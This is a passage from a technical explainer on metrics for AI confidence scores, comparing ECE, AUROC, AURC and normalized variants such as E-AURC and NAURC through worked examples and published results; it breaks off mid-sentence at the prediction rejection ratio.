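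Rank-calibration error shares a weakness with ECE, though. Its condition requires accuracy to fall whenever uncertainty rises, but the size of the fall doesn't matter. A constant score also satisfies the condition, because its uncertainty never rises. Methods A, B and C therefore all have a rank-calibration error of zero. The metric can stand in for ECE when scores have no natural scale, but it can't replace AUROC.

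### Lower ECE, same ranking

*Hallucination-Resistant, Domain-Specific Research Assistant with Self-Evaluation and Vector-Grounded Retrieval* (Bhavsar, Ereifej and Gurusami, 2025) reports both kinds of metric before and after isotonic regression. The assistant answers questions about photonics and rates its own ability to answer on a five-step scale from 0 to 1. On 60 questions, isotonic regression roughly halved ECE, from 0.325 to 0.164, but AURC barely changed, from 0.079 to 0.076.

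The lower AURC doesn't support Bhavsar and colleagues' interpretation that discrimination between right and wrong answers improved. Isotonic regression can't reverse the order of any two of the five ratings, so it can affect AURC only by merging ratings or, if they used several maps, through small differences between the maps. A change of 0.003 on 60 questions could easily be chance. The fall in ECE is much larger, as one would expect if the original scores were consistently too high.

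Rabanser and Papernot explain why the ranking does not change. They define the selective classification gap as the difference between the accuracy of the answers a system keeps and the accuracy it would have if every correct answer ranked above every wrong one. If a recalibration map preserves the order of the scores, a system that keeps the most confident half of its answers keeps the same half as before, so its accuracy and the gap do not change.

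They tested this with image classifiers of three sizes on CIFAR-100, a set of small photographs in 100 categories. For each classifier they compared four scores:

- the highest class probability;
- the same probability after temperature scaling;
- the probability from a network trained with a method that relabels uncertain examples during training;
- the average of five separately trained networks.

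Temperature scaling improved ECE for all three classifiers but hardly changed the gap. The relabelling method reduced the gap slightly, and averaging five networks reduced it most. Both methods also change the classifier's predictions, so the gain may not come from better ranking alone. The main experiments used images and synthetic data, not language models, but the argument about order is mathematical and applies to any kind of model.

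Rabanser and Papernot conclude that narrowing the gap takes new information about each answer, such as the model's internal activations or disagreement between several models. They suggest testing for room to improve by training a separate predictor to guess which answers are wrong. If the predictor does better than the model's own confidence, the confidence score lacks information that could improve how it ranks answers.

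*Annotation-Efficient Universal Honesty Alignment* (Ni, Bi and colleagues, 2025) gives the clearest example for language models of a low ECE with poor discrimination. It compares confidence methods on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, using factual questions that call for a short free-form answer. The averages below cover five datasets. Thermometer and DACA are both based on temperature scaling. EliCal, the paper's own method, first trains the model to predict how much its sampled answers will agree with each other, then adjusts the predictions with 1,000 labelled answers.

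| | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| EliCal | 0.05 | 0.844 |
| Thermometer | 0.06 | 0.595 |
| DACA | 0.10 | 0.677 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.16 | 0.736 |
| Token probability (geometric mean) | 0.39 | 0.648 |

Thermometer is second by ECE and last by AUROC. The contrast is sharper on ComplexWebQuestions, a dataset outside these five, where Thermometer had an ECE of 0.01 and an AUROC of 0.570, compared with 0.16 and 0.775 for agreement between samples.

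Ni and colleagues found that the two temperature methods mostly produced very high temperatures, between 5 and 10. This lowered confidence on all questions and brought it closer to the model's accuracy, which averaged only 36% over the study's ten datasets. The resulting scores are close to constant. AUROC was probably already weak before scaling, since changing the temperature reorders answers only to a limited extent. EliCal did well on both metrics, so a low ECE doesn't have to come at the expense of ranking.

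They also describe a subtler version of the problem. When they trained a model on the labelled answers alone, without the first stage, its ECE was usually about as low as EliCal's, but its AUROC was worse when labels were scarce. They suspect that it had learned little more than the average accuracy.

### Comparisons with different winners

#### Stated confidence and token probability

Kim and Kang's study contains a disagreement that recalibration could remove. They compared stated confidence with token probability on the same answers, and the averages over their 20 combinations of model and dataset were as follows:

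| | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Stated confidence | 0.433 | 0.702 | 0.444 |
| Token probability after a bare question | 0.309 | 0.568 | 0.496 |
| Token probability after the answering prompt | 0.308 | 0.757 | 0.392 |

Token probability measured after a bare question has a lower ECE than stated confidence but does worse on both ranking metrics. When it is measured after the prompt that produced the answer, it does better than stated confidence on all three metrics.

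The two token scores have almost the same ECE, but their errors mostly run in opposite directions. After a bare question, the average score was below the model's accuracy in 18 of the 20 cases. After the answering prompt, it was above accuracy in all 20. ECE uses the absolute size of each gap, so it doesn't distinguish underconfidence from overconfidence.

Recalibration corrects both errors but does not remove the difference in ranking. When Kim and Kang fitted an isotonic map in each context, the Brier score was 0.196 for the bare question and 0.170 for the answering prompt. Similarly, the high ECE of stated confidence comes mostly from its scale, so after recalibration it would probably be a better choice than token probability after a bare question, as AUROC and AURC already suggest.

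The same study shows how easily an ECE ranking can shift when the scores are not recalibrated. Kim and Kang switched from a lenient rule for marking answers correct to exact matching, which lowered accuracy by 0.106 on average in the 15 cases where they compared the two rules. When token probability was measured after a bare question, the switch moved the difference in ECE between the two methods by 0.181, in favour of token probability every time. This happened because stated confidence was above accuracy and token probability was mostly below it, so lowering accuracy raised the ECE of stated confidence and reduced that of token probability. The difference in AUROC moved by only 0.033. When token probability was taken from the answering prompt, both scores were already too high, and the difference in ECE moved by just 0.005.

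#### Reasoning models

*How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (Khanmohammadi, Miahi and colleagues, 2026) introduces a much larger benchmark of 347,496 written-out solutions from six open reasoning models to medical, legal, financial, mathematical and general questions. Most of the confidence methods tested are small neural networks trained to predict whether the final answer is correct. ETTIN takes the text of the whole solution as input, and ETTIN-HGA adds a layer that represents how the solution divides into steps. GNN-SR-Transformer uses the reasoning model's internal activations at each step and the connections between steps.

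| | ECE (lower is better) | AUROC (higher is better) | Brier score (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| ETTIN | 0.160 | 0.672 | 0.217 |
| ETTIN-HGA | 0.148 | 0.670 | 0.211 |
| GNN-SR-Transformer | 0.175 | 0.656 | 0.208 |
| Stated confidence | 0.279 | 0.603 | 0.307 |

Khanmohammadi and colleagues' main results rank ten methods similarly by ECE and by AUROC, with a rank correlation of about 0.8. ETTIN has the best AUROC and ETTIN-HGA has the best ECE, which they describe as a persistent trade-off between discrimination and calibration. However, ETTIN leads ETTIN-HGA by only 0.002 in AUROC, and the standard deviations reported for the two methods are 0.04 and 0.03. The two are therefore practically level on AUROC, so there is hardly a trade-off between them.

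The way Khanmohammadi and colleagues tuned the methods gives better evidence of a conflict between discrimination and calibration. In preliminary experiments, choosing settings by AUROC alone often led to very poor calibration, much as Li and colleagues found when they varied the settings of their own method. Khanmohammadi and colleagues therefore chose settings by a weighted average, with 60% of the weight on AUROC and 40% on one minus ECE. The final rankings partly reflect those weights. Someone who plans to recalibrate afterwards could tune for AUROC alone.

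They also argue that reliable calibration requires explicit information about the steps of a solution, because adding it lowered ETTIN's ECE from 0.160 to 0.148. A two-parameter recalibration map fitted to ETTIN's scores might lower ECE as much, and it would not change ETTIN's AUROC. However, suitable labelled answers for fitting the map are hard to find. The test questions came from different datasets than the training questions, so a map fitted on the training datasets might not work on the test questions.

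Recalibration would also do little for MedMCQA, the set of medical exam questions. Nearly all the methods had flat calibration curves there, meaning accuracy hardly rose with confidence. A map fitted to such scores would make them nearly constant. ECE would improve, but the scores would still barely indicate which answers were wrong.

#### Agreement, stated confidence and P(True) on GPQA

*When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?* (Ding, 2026) compared four scores on 50 difficult multiple-choice science questions from the GPQA dataset, with gpt-4.1-mini. The fourth score averages an answer's ranks on the other signals. Rank correlation here is the correlation between the order of the scores and whether the model's most common answer was correct.

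| | Rank correlation (higher is better) | AURC (lower is better) | ECE (lower is better) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between samples | 0.31 | 0.44 | 0.30 |
| Stated confidence (39 questions) | 0.21 | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| P(True) | 0.19 | 0.41 | 0.39 |
| Average of ranks | 0.30 | 0.37 | 0.13 |

Again, a different method is best on each metric: agreement has the highest rank correlation, stated confidence the best AURC, and the average of ranks the best ECE. Recalibration can't resolve the difference between rank correlation and AURC, because both depend only on the order of the confidence scores. They differ in how much weight they give to errors at different points in the ranking.

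In this case there may be no real disagreement between the metrics. Ding could extract a stated confidence for only 39 of the 50 questions, and warns that these form a favourable subset, so stated confidence's AURC of 0.30 is not comparable with the others. Without stated confidence, the average of ranks has the best AURC and the best ECE, and its rank correlation is only 0.01 below that of agreement. The 95% interval for agreement's rank correlation runs from 0.05 to 0.57. If the model was right on about half of the questions, that corresponds to an AUROC between roughly 0.53 and 0.83, so 50 questions are far too few to rank these methods.

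The low ECE of the averaged ranks also needs careful interpretation, because ranking, like min-max normalization, imposes a scale unrelated to accuracy. Ranks scaled from 0 to 1 average about 0.5, however accurate the model is. In Ding's larger set of runs, gpt-4.1-mini's most common answer was right on about half of the GPQA questions, so the average confidence would be close to the accuracy by coincidence. On a test where the model was right 90% of the time, the same score would have an ECE of at least 0.4.

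Those larger runs also show a limit to recalibrating agreement scores. On GPQA, at least 80% of the samples from gpt-4.1, the larger model, agreed with each other in 77% of cases. The answer they agreed on was wrong in 48% of those cases. Recalibration could lower all of these scores to about 0.5, which would fairly warn the reader about the error rate, but it could not separate the wrong answers from the right ones.

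## Drawing a risk-coverage curve and computing its area

A system that withholds its least confident answers uses only the order of the confidence scores, which recalibration hardly changes. A risk-coverage curve shows how good that order is by plotting selective risk, the error rate among the answers the system gives, against coverage, the share of questions it answers. If correct answers tend to score higher than wrong ones, risk falls as the system withholds more, and the curve shows how fast.

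### From scores to a curve

To draw the curve and compute the area under it:

1. Sort the *N* answers by confidence, highest first.
2. Keep the first answer only and record the error rate, which is 0 or 1.
3. Keep the first two answers and record the error rate again. Continue until all *N* are included.
4. Plot the error rate for the top *k* answers against coverage, *k*/*N*.
5. Average the *N* error rates. This average is the AURC, the area under the risk-coverage curve.

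If *e_j* is 1 when the *j*-th most confident answer is wrong and 0 when it is right, then

$$\text{AURC} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=1}^{N}\frac{1}{k}\sum_{j=1}^{k} e_j$$

Franc, Prusa and Voracek (2021), in *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers*, interpret the area under the risk-coverage curve as the expected risk if someone picks the target coverage uniformly at random.

Methods A, B and C from the running example assign tied scores to many answers, so sorting by score doesn't fully determine the order of the answers. The values below are averages over all possible orderings of the tied answers.

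| | Risk at 25% coverage | At 50% | At 75% | At 100% | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.400 |
| Method B | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.103 |
| Method C | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.30 | 0.40 | 0.199 |

Method A's scores are all the same, so withholding answers doesn't change its expected error rate. Method B ranks all 12 correct answers first, so its risk is zero up to 60% coverage. For Method C, the top ten answers include one error. Keeping five more adds 3.5 errors on average, which makes the risk 4.5/15 = 0.30 at 75% coverage. All three curves end at 0.40, the error rate when the system withholds nothing. AURC ranks the methods B, C, A from best to worst, as AUROC does. AURC also depends on the model's error rate, so these values are comparable only because the three methods score the same answers.

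An accuracy-rejection curve contains the same information as a risk-coverage curve. It plots the accuracy of the kept answers against the share withheld, so the area under it is one minus AURC if both use the same rule for ties and endpoints. Nadeem, Zucker and Hanczar (2009), in *Accuracy-Rejection Curves (ARCs) for Comparing Classification Methods with a Reject Option*, introduced the curve to compare classifiers on gene-expression data and suggested that its area might be useful.

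Papers differ slightly in how they compute AURC. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) joins the points with straight lines and divides the area by the width of the coverage range, which runs from 1/*N* to 1. Method B's AURC would then be 0.098 instead of 0.103. Such differences shrink as *N* grows, but they can matter when someone copies a baseline's AURC from another paper.

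### Why AURC and AUROC can disagree

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets two wrong. Ordering the answers from most to least confident, one confidence method ranks the two errors 1st and 10th, and another ranks them 5th and 6th. Pairing each correct answer with each error gives 8 × 2 = 16 pairs. In the first ranking, all eight correct answers rank below one error and above the other. In the second, four correct answers rank above both errors and four rank below both. The correct answer ranks higher in 8 of the 16 pairs under either method, so both rankings have an AUROC of 0.5.

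Their selective risks are very different:

| Answers kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | AURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.33 | 0.25 | 0.20 | 0.17 | 0.14 | 0.13 | 0.11 | 0.20 | 0.303 |
| Errors at ranks 5 and 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0.20 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.25 | 0.22 | 0.20 | 0.149 |

The first AURC is about twice the second, even though accuracy and AUROC are the same. To see why, consider how much a single error contributes. An error at rank *t* is among the kept answers whenever *k* is at least *t*, and each time it adds 1/*k* to the selective risk. Its total contribution to AURC is therefore

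$$\frac{1}{N}\sum_{k=t}^{N}\frac{1}{k}$$

With ten answers, an error at rank 1 adds 0.293 to the area and an error at rank 10 adds 0.010, for a total of 0.303. Errors at ranks 5 and 6 add 0.085 and 0.065.

AUROC and AURC also respond differently when an error moves down the ranking. If an error at rank *t* swaps places with a correct answer just below it, AUROC rises by the same amount whatever the value of *t*, while AURC falls by 1/(*Nt*). With *N* = 10 answers, AURC falls by 0.1 for a swap at the top and 0.011 for one at the bottom.

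This sensitivity makes AURC vulnerable to labelling mistakes among the most confident answers. If a grader wrongly marks the most confident of 1,000 answers as an error, AURC rises by 0.0075, about 7.5 times as much as for an average error.

Real confidence scores can produce the same disagreement. Cochran (2026), in *Chain-of-Thought Entropy as a Reliability Signal*, had four models solve mathematics problems step by step. After each step, Cochran sampled five short continuations and used entropy to measure how much their final answers disagreed. One confidence signal was the entropy after the last step, and another was the number of times the entropy had risen between steps. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, the final entropy had a better AUROC than the count (0.728 against 0.700) but a slightly worse AURC (0.126 against 0.123). The AURC gap of 0.003 comes from a single run and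 is too small to justify choosing one signal over the other.

### AURC as a weighted error rate

Averaged over all ranks, an error contributes 1/*N* to AURC, the same as it contributes to the ordinary error rate. AURC is therefore an error rate that gives more weight to errors made with higher confidence. The expected AURC of a random ranking equals the model's error rate, as does Method A's.

Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2025), in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve*, work out the weights for an unlimited supply of questions. Let *G* be the share of answers whose confidence is no higher than that of a given answer, and let *e* be 1 if that answer is wrong and 0 otherwise. Then

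$$\text{AURC} = \mathbb{E}\bigl[-\ln(1-G)\; e\,\bigr]$$

The logarithm comes from the sum above. For a large test set, the sum of 1/*k* from *k* = *t* to *N* is close to ln(*N*/*t*), where *t*/*N* = 1 − *G* is the share of answers with higher confidence.

An error at the median confidence has a weight of 0.69. The weight rises to 2.3 if only 10% of answers have higher confidence, and to 4.6 if only 1% do. The most confident tenth of the answers accounts for 33% of the total weight, and the least confident half accounts for 15%.

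A test set is a sample of the questions a system might face, so its AURC is an estimate. Zhou and colleagues show that the usual formula is equivalent to weighting each error by *H_N* − *H_{N−r}*, where *H_n* = 1 + 1/2 + … + 1/*n* and *r* is the answer's rank counted from the least confident. *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) also writes AURC with these harmonic numbers, assuming no ties. The simpler weight −ln(1 − *r*/(*N* + 1)) is always smaller. For the ranking with errors at positions 1 and 10, it gives an AURC of 0.249 instead of 0.303.

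Both estimates are biased on small samples but converge on the true value as the number of answers, *N*, grows. Their error shrinks at least as fast as √(ln *N*/*N*), which is slightly slower than the 1/√*N* rate for an ordinary average. Going from 1,000 to 4,000 answers reduces the error bound to about 55% of its original size, compared with 50% for an ordinary average.

The largest weights are the least certain. Zhou and colleagues' formula for the squared error implies that, with 1,000 answers, the weight for the middle answer is typically off by about 0.03, while the weight for the most confident answer, about 7.5, is typically off by 1.3. A few confident errors can therefore change AURC a lot from one test set to another, so a comparison needs a confidence interval, which can be estimated by, for example, resampling the questions.

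Zhou and colleagues tested the estimates on image classifiers and on models that predict the star rating of Amazon reviews. They split each test set into batches of 8 to 1,024 examples and compared the batch estimates with the AURC of the whole set. Both estimates got closer to the whole-set AURC as the batches grew.

The SELE score, a simpler substitute that Franc and colleagues had proposed for training, did not always improve with batch size. It divides the number of errors among the top *k* answers by *N* instead of *k*, which is essentially what later work calls the area under the generalized risk-coverage curve (AUGRC). The SELE score was usually well below AURC, and twice the score was usually above it. Franc and colleagues state a theorem that AURC is never more than twice the SELE score, but this isn't true of every ranking. If the only errors among ten answers are at ranks 1 and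 10, the SELE score is 0.11 and AURC is 0.303.

### What the area hides

The curves for the two ten-answer rankings cross. The ranking with errors at ranks 5 and 6 has the lower risk when the system keeps fewer than five answers, while the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10 has the lower risk when it keeps six to nine. A system that has to answer most questions would do better with the second ranking, even though its AURC is twice as high, because most of that AURC comes from coverages below 50%, which such a system would never use.

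Nadeem and colleagues found crossing curves in 43 of 90 experiments on simulated gene-expression data. In one experiment, a support vector machine was about 87% accurate and a random forest 85% when neither withheld any predictions, but the forest was more accurate when both withheld half. Unlike these classifiers, confidence methods that score the same answers always have the same risk at full coverage, but their curves can still cross at lower coverage.

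One remedy is to average the risk only over coverages that the system might use. For coverages from 60% to 100%, the average risk is 0.15 when the errors are at ranks 1 and 10, and 0.26 when they are at ranks 5 and 6. AURC ranks these two cases in the opposite order.

The coverage range also changed the order of methods in Cochran's data. He was reproducing an earlier study that reported AURC without stating its range, so he computed the area both over the full curve and up to 73.7% coverage. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school problems, he compared the final entropy with a yes-or-no signal for whether entropy never rose. The final entropy was better over the full curve (0.126 against 0.131) but worse over the shorter range (0.119 against 0.110).

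#### Measuring one point on the curve

If the requirements are known, a single point on the curve is easier to interpret than an area. There are two ways to choose it:

- **Selective risk at fixed coverage** is the error rate when the system answers a given share of the questions. It suits a system with a fixed capacity for human review. If staff can check 20% of the answers, the relevant figure is the risk at 80% coverage.
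- **Coverage at fixed risk** is the largest share of questions the system can answer while keeping the error rate at or below a limit.

*Knowing When Not to Answer* (2026) gives the risk at 80% and 90% coverage, and *Knowing When to Answer* (2026) gives the coverage at 1%, 5%, 10% and 20% risk. Both also give AURC. For the ten-answer rankings, these measures come out as follows:

| | Errors at ranks 1 and 10 | Errors at ranks 5 and 6 |
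| --- | --- | --- |
| AURC (lower is better) | 0.303 | 0.149 |
| Risk at 80% coverage (lower is better) | 0.125 | 0.25 |
| Coverage at 15% risk (higher is better) | 90% | 40% |
| Coverage at 10% risk (higher is better) | 0% | 40% |

Lowering the risk limit from 15% to 10% reverses the result, because the first ranking's risk never falls below 11%. Using only ten answers exaggerates the effect, but coverage at a fixed risk can also jump on larger test sets when the curve is nearly flat close to the limit. Reporting coverage at several limits is safer than reporting it at one.

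Coverage at fixed risk is also optimistic if it is measured on the same answers used to choose the threshold. Sun, Sun and Geng (2026) acknowledge in *The Score Granularity Gap in Black-Box LLM Classification* that this applies to their own figures, which use the best threshold in hindsight. A deployed system has to use a threshold chosen on other labelled answers, so its risk on new answers may exceed the limit.

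Their study also shows how the choice of thresholds can distort the measure. They tried 200 evenly spaced thresholds between 0 and 1, but GPT-4o-mini's token probabilities were mostly above 0.99, where there were almost no thresholds to separate them. Temperature scaling spread the scores out, and the measured coverage at 5% risk rose from between 0% and 5% to between 63% and 75%, depending on the dataset. The scaling didn't change the order of the answers, so using the observed scores as thresholds would have shown no gain.

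### Ties and stated confidence

Stated percentages cluster around a few values, so many answers tie. Sun and colleagues tested nine language models on three sets of yes-or-no questions, for 25 combinations. Across these combinations, stated confidence had a median of six distinct levels at which a threshold could separate answers, and a median of 58% of answers shared the most common level. A threshold has to accept or withhold tied answers together, so the real risk-coverage curve consists of a few separate points.

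There are three common ways to fill the gaps, and they give different areas:

| AURC | Linear | Random order within ties | Stepwise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Method A | 0.20 | 0.40 | 0.40 |
| Method B | 0.08 | 0.10 | 0.16 |
| Method C | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |

**Linear interpolation** joins the points with straight lines. It usually also adds a point at zero coverage and zero risk, following Nadeem and colleagues' convention that accuracy is 100% when the system withholds every answer. For Method A, the line then rises from 0 to 0.40, which halves the area, as if the constant score could identify safe answers.

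**Random order within ties** gives the values in the earlier table. It describes a system that can accept some of the tied answers at random. Franc and colleagues' optimal strategy does this to reach a coverage that includes only part of a tied group.

**Stepwise interpolation** describes a system that can't do this. To reach a given coverage, the system has to accept the entire next tied group, so its risk is the risk after accepting that group. Method B, for example, has a risk of 0.40 at every coverage above 60%.

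Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026) show in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification* that the choice can reverse a published ranking. They compared five confidence methods on four text classification datasets. On the film review dataset, Qwen3-32B stated only eight different confidence values, and more than half of its answers had a confidence of exactly 95%. The table gives the area under the accuracy-rejection curve for Qwen3-32B, averaged over the four datasets, where higher is better.

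| | Linear | Stepwise | Answers with one of the five most common scores |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Agreement between four samples | 0.808 | 0.683 | 100% |
| Stated confidence | 0.758 | 0.713 | 92% |
| Stated confidence, best of two guesses | 0.757 | 0.731 | 93% |
| Average of four stated confidences | 0.741 | 0.734 | 45% |
| Token probability | 0.723 | 0.723 | 0% |

Agreement between samples drops from first place to last. It also drops from first to last among the four methods for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for which token probabilities weren't available.

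Linear interpolation inflates the values for coarse scores so much that a constant score would get a higher value than any of the five methods. Random scores got 0.652 on the same datasets, which should be close to the model's accuracy, so a constant score would get about (1 + 0.652)/2 = 0.83.

Merdjanovska and colleagues found that several research teams had computed this area with the `auc()` function of the Python library scikit-learn, which interpolates linearly. They recommend stepwise interpolation as the standard and argue that random tie-breaking is nearly as optimistic as the linear method. That claim is roughly true between two thresholds, but not within the most confident group of answers, where random tie-breaking keeps the accuracy flat and the linear method raises it towards 100%. When all four samples agree for most answers, that group makes up most of the curve, so random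 tie-breaking would probably have removed most of the inflation as well.

Either random or stepwise treatment is defensible, depending on whether the system can split a tied group. Random treatment doesn't require any actual shuffling. Suppose the groups with higher scores contain *m* answers and *E* errors, and the tied group contains *g* answers and *h* errors. After accepting *j* answers from the tied group, the expected selective risk is

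$$\frac{E + h\,j/g}{m+j}$$

Leaving ties in whatever order the software returns them is much worse. Method A gets an AURC of 0.10, the same as a perfect ranking, if the file lists correct answers first, and 0.75 if it lists wrong answers first.

Ties can also distort a comparison at fixed coverage. Cochran wanted to compare a trained filter with a simpler signal at the same coverage, but many of the filter's scores were tied. In one case the simpler signal accepted 59.3% of the answers and the filter accepted 87.3%. The filter had no clear advantage for any model in this comparison. When Cochran accepted the same number of answers from each and broke ties at random, the filter had a clear advantage on both sets of problems for the study's main model.

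#### Getting finer scores

Recalibration can't separate tied answers because it gives equal scores the same new value. Asking the model for more digits doesn't work well either. When Sun and colleagues requested three decimal places, the scores ranked the answers less well in all six cases they tried.

Merdjanovska and colleagues had more success with the probabilities behind the stated number. When a model writes "95", it also assigns some probability to other digits in each position, and averaging over the possible digits gives a finer score. On the film reviews, this increased the number of distinct values from 8 to 630. To reach 98% accuracy, the system had to withhold 28.1% of the answers instead of 39.7%. The method needs token probabilities, which many commercial services don't provide.

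But more confidence levels don't guarantee a better curve. Sun and colleagues also asked each model ten narrower questions about every item and used a regression to combine the results, which raised the median number of levels from 6 to 228. The regression score had a better AURC than the single stated confidence in 10 of the 25 combinations and a worse one in 12.

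## How accuracy enters AURC, and what the corrected metrics repair

Suppose a model gets 5% of its answers wrong and its confidence scores are random. Withholding the answers with the lowest scores doesn't help, so the expected error rate is 5% at every coverage and the AURC is 0.05. Another model gets 30% of its answers wrong but scores every correct answer higher than every wrong one. Its AURC is also 0.05. Cattelan and Silva (2023), in *How to Fix a Broken Confidence Estimator*, use an AURC of 0.05 to explain why the metric means little unless the reader also knows the model's error rate.

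The problem arises when a study compares different models or datasets, or when a confidence method also changes the answers. It doesn't affect the comparison of Methods A, B and C, because all three score the same answers.

*What Can We Learn from the Selective Prediction and Uncertainty Estimation Performance* (Galil, Dabbah and El-Yaniv, 2023) compares 523 image classifiers. EfficientNet-V2-XL had better accuracy and AURC than ViT-B/32-SAM, but no confidence threshold raised its accuracy above 95%. ViT-B/32-SAM was more than 95% accurate at every coverage below 50%. Someone who needed accuracy above 95% and chose between the two by AURC would have picked the wrong classifier.

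### The AURC of a perfect ranking

The corrections to AURC start from the best value that a model could get with its existing answers. Let *r* be the error rate. A perfect ranking puts all the correct answers first, so the selective risk is zero up to a coverage of 1 − *r*. Every further answer is wrong. At a higher coverage *c*, the accepted errors make up *c* − (1 − *r*) of all questions, and dividing by *c* gives the selective risk. The area is therefore

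$$\text{AURC}^* = \int_{1-r}^{1}\frac{c-(1-r)}{c}\,dc = r + (1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Geifman, Uziel and El-Yaniv (2018) derive this formula in *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers*. It gives a best possible AURC of 0.001 for an error rate of 5%, 0.050 for 30% and 0.153 for 50%. When the error rate *r* is small, the result is close to *r*²/2, so halving the error rate cuts it to about a quarter.

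The integral assumes an unlimited supply of questions. With *N* answers, of which *n*₀ are wrong, the exact value is

$$\text{AURC}^* = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{n_0}\frac{i}{N-n_0+i}$$

The sum and the integral differed by only 0.00002 on Geifman and colleagues' test set of 10,000 images. On the 20 answers in the running example, the sum gives 0.103 and the integral 0.094. The sum is necessary for small test sets because the integral makes a perfect ranking like Method B's appear to have room for improvement.

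### E-AURC: subtracting the best possible value

To allow comparisons across problems, Geifman and colleagues introduced **excess AURC (E-AURC)**, which is AURC minus the AURC of a perfect ranking at the same accuracy. A perfect ranking always gets 0, so E-AURC separates the two models at the start of this section, giving 0 to the one with perfect confidence and 0.049 to the one with random confidence.

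It works only at the perfect end of the scale. The AURC of a random ranking equals the error rate, so its expected E-AURC is

$$r - \text{AURC}^* = -(1-r)\ln(1-r)$$

Random scores have an excess AURC (E-AURC) of 0.049 when the model's error rate is 5% and 0.250 when it is 30%, even though they are equally uninformative in both cases. The value peaks at 0.368, when the model is right about 37% of the time, and falls as accuracy drops further.

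Galil and colleagues show the same thing with two models, one 20% accurate and the other 80%, that each give every answer the same confidence. Neither model's confidence helps distinguish correct answers from incorrect ones, but their E-AURCs are 0.318 and 0.178, so the more accurate model gets the better score.

The effect can be large in published results. *Uncertainty-Aware Calibrated Clinical Text Classification with Large Language Models* (Sharma, Patel and colleagues, 2026) proposes M-SMC, a method for diagnosing written medical cases. A language model writes descriptions of each candidate diagnosis, and M-SMC checks which descriptions resemble the actual case. On published case reports with seven possible diagnoses, M-SMC had a much lower E-AURC than the usual confidence methods. Sharma and colleagues call this a roughly thirty-fold difference in ranking quality, on the grounds that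 E-AURC removes the effect of accuracy.

But M-SMC also chooses the diagnosis, and it was right far more often than the other methods. Random scores at its accuracy would have an E-AURC of about 0.039, which is already lower than that of every baseline:

| | Accuracy | E-AURC | E-AURC of random scores | Share of the random value |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| M-SMC | 0.960 | 0.004 | 0.039 | 0.09 |
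| Option probability | 0.464 | 0.110 | 0.356 | 0.31 |
| Stated confidence | 0.536 | 0.152 | 0.334 | 0.45 |
| Agreement between prompts | 0.520 | 0.167 | 0.340 | 0.49 |
| Agreement between samples | 0.767 | 0.153 | 0.203 | 0.75 |

The last two columns are approximate because they apply the formula to the reported averages over six language models. M-SMC still ranks its answers best by this measure, which agrees with its AUROC of 0.923 against 0.760 for the best baseline, but its lead is about three- to eight-fold rather than thirty-fold.

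Another simple precaution is to report the model's accuracy next to the area, as *Walking Through Uncertainty* (2026) does for language models that take audio input. The paper uses the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, which would equal the accuracy if the scores were random, so the difference between the two measures what the confidence score adds. The largest possible difference is the same −(1 − *r*) ln(1 − *r*), so it still depends on accuracy.

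### NAURC: fixing both ends of the scale

The share in the last column of the table is the **normalized AURC (NAURC)**, which Cattelan and Silva propose as a repair for E-AURC:

$$\text{NAURC} = \frac{\text{AURC}-\text{AURC}^*}{r-\text{AURC}^*}$$

NAURC is 0 for a perfect ranking and averages 1 for a random ranking, whatever the accuracy. For Methods A, B and C, it is 1, 0 and 0.32. On any fixed set of answers, NAURC is a rescaled AURC, so it ranks confidence methods in the same order as AURC. Cattelan and Silva want this property because they tune confidence methods to minimise AURC, and tuning for AUROC could lead to different settings.

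They used NAURC to study 84 image classifiers trained on ImageNet. EfficientNet-V2-XL, the classifier with the unusable confidence, had a NAURC of 0.44 with its highest class probability as the score. Rescaling each image's logits and using the largest one as the score reduced this to 0.17. The classifier's predictions did not change, but it could now classify 55% of the images with an error rate of 2%, which it could not previously reach at any coverage. For VGG16, an older and less accurate classifier, the highest class probability already had a NAURC of 0.18, and none of the alternatives was noticeably better.

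AURC alone would have made these cases harder to tell apart, because it reflects both VGG16's weak predictions and the quality of its confidence scores.

#### What normalization leaves

NAURC keeps AURC's heavy weight on confident errors. The two ten-answer rankings from the previous section both have an AUROC of 0.5, but the one with errors at ranks 1 and 10 looks much worse than random under NAURC (1.61), while the one with errors at ranks 5 and 6 looks better than random (0.70).

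Nor does normalization remove the effect of accuracy between the two ends. Suppose a score has two levels, and 3/4 of the correct answers and 1/8 of the wrong ones get the higher level, as in Method C. The AUROC is 0.8125 whatever the accuracy. With an unlimited supply of questions and random order within ties, the other metrics come out as follows:

| Error rate | AURC | E-AURC | NAURC |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
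| 5% | 0.015 | 0.014 | 0.28 |
| 30% | 0.127 | 0.077 | 0.31 |
| 80% | 0.615 | 0.137 | 0.43 |

NAURC changes far less than the other two, but it still changes, which matters for one of Cattelan and Silva's findings. After tuning every classifier's confidence, Cattelan and Silva still found lower NAURCs for the more accurate classifiers, and they conclude that better predictive models are also better at predicting their own failures. That may be right, but part of the trend could come from the metric. Comparing AUROCs would help separate the two explanations, although AUROC has its own problems when accuracies differ.

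### The prediction rejection ratio

Language model studies often use the same correction under another name. The **prediction rejection ratio (PRR)** compares a confidence method's improvement over random rejection with the improvement from a perfect ranking. In terms of AURC,

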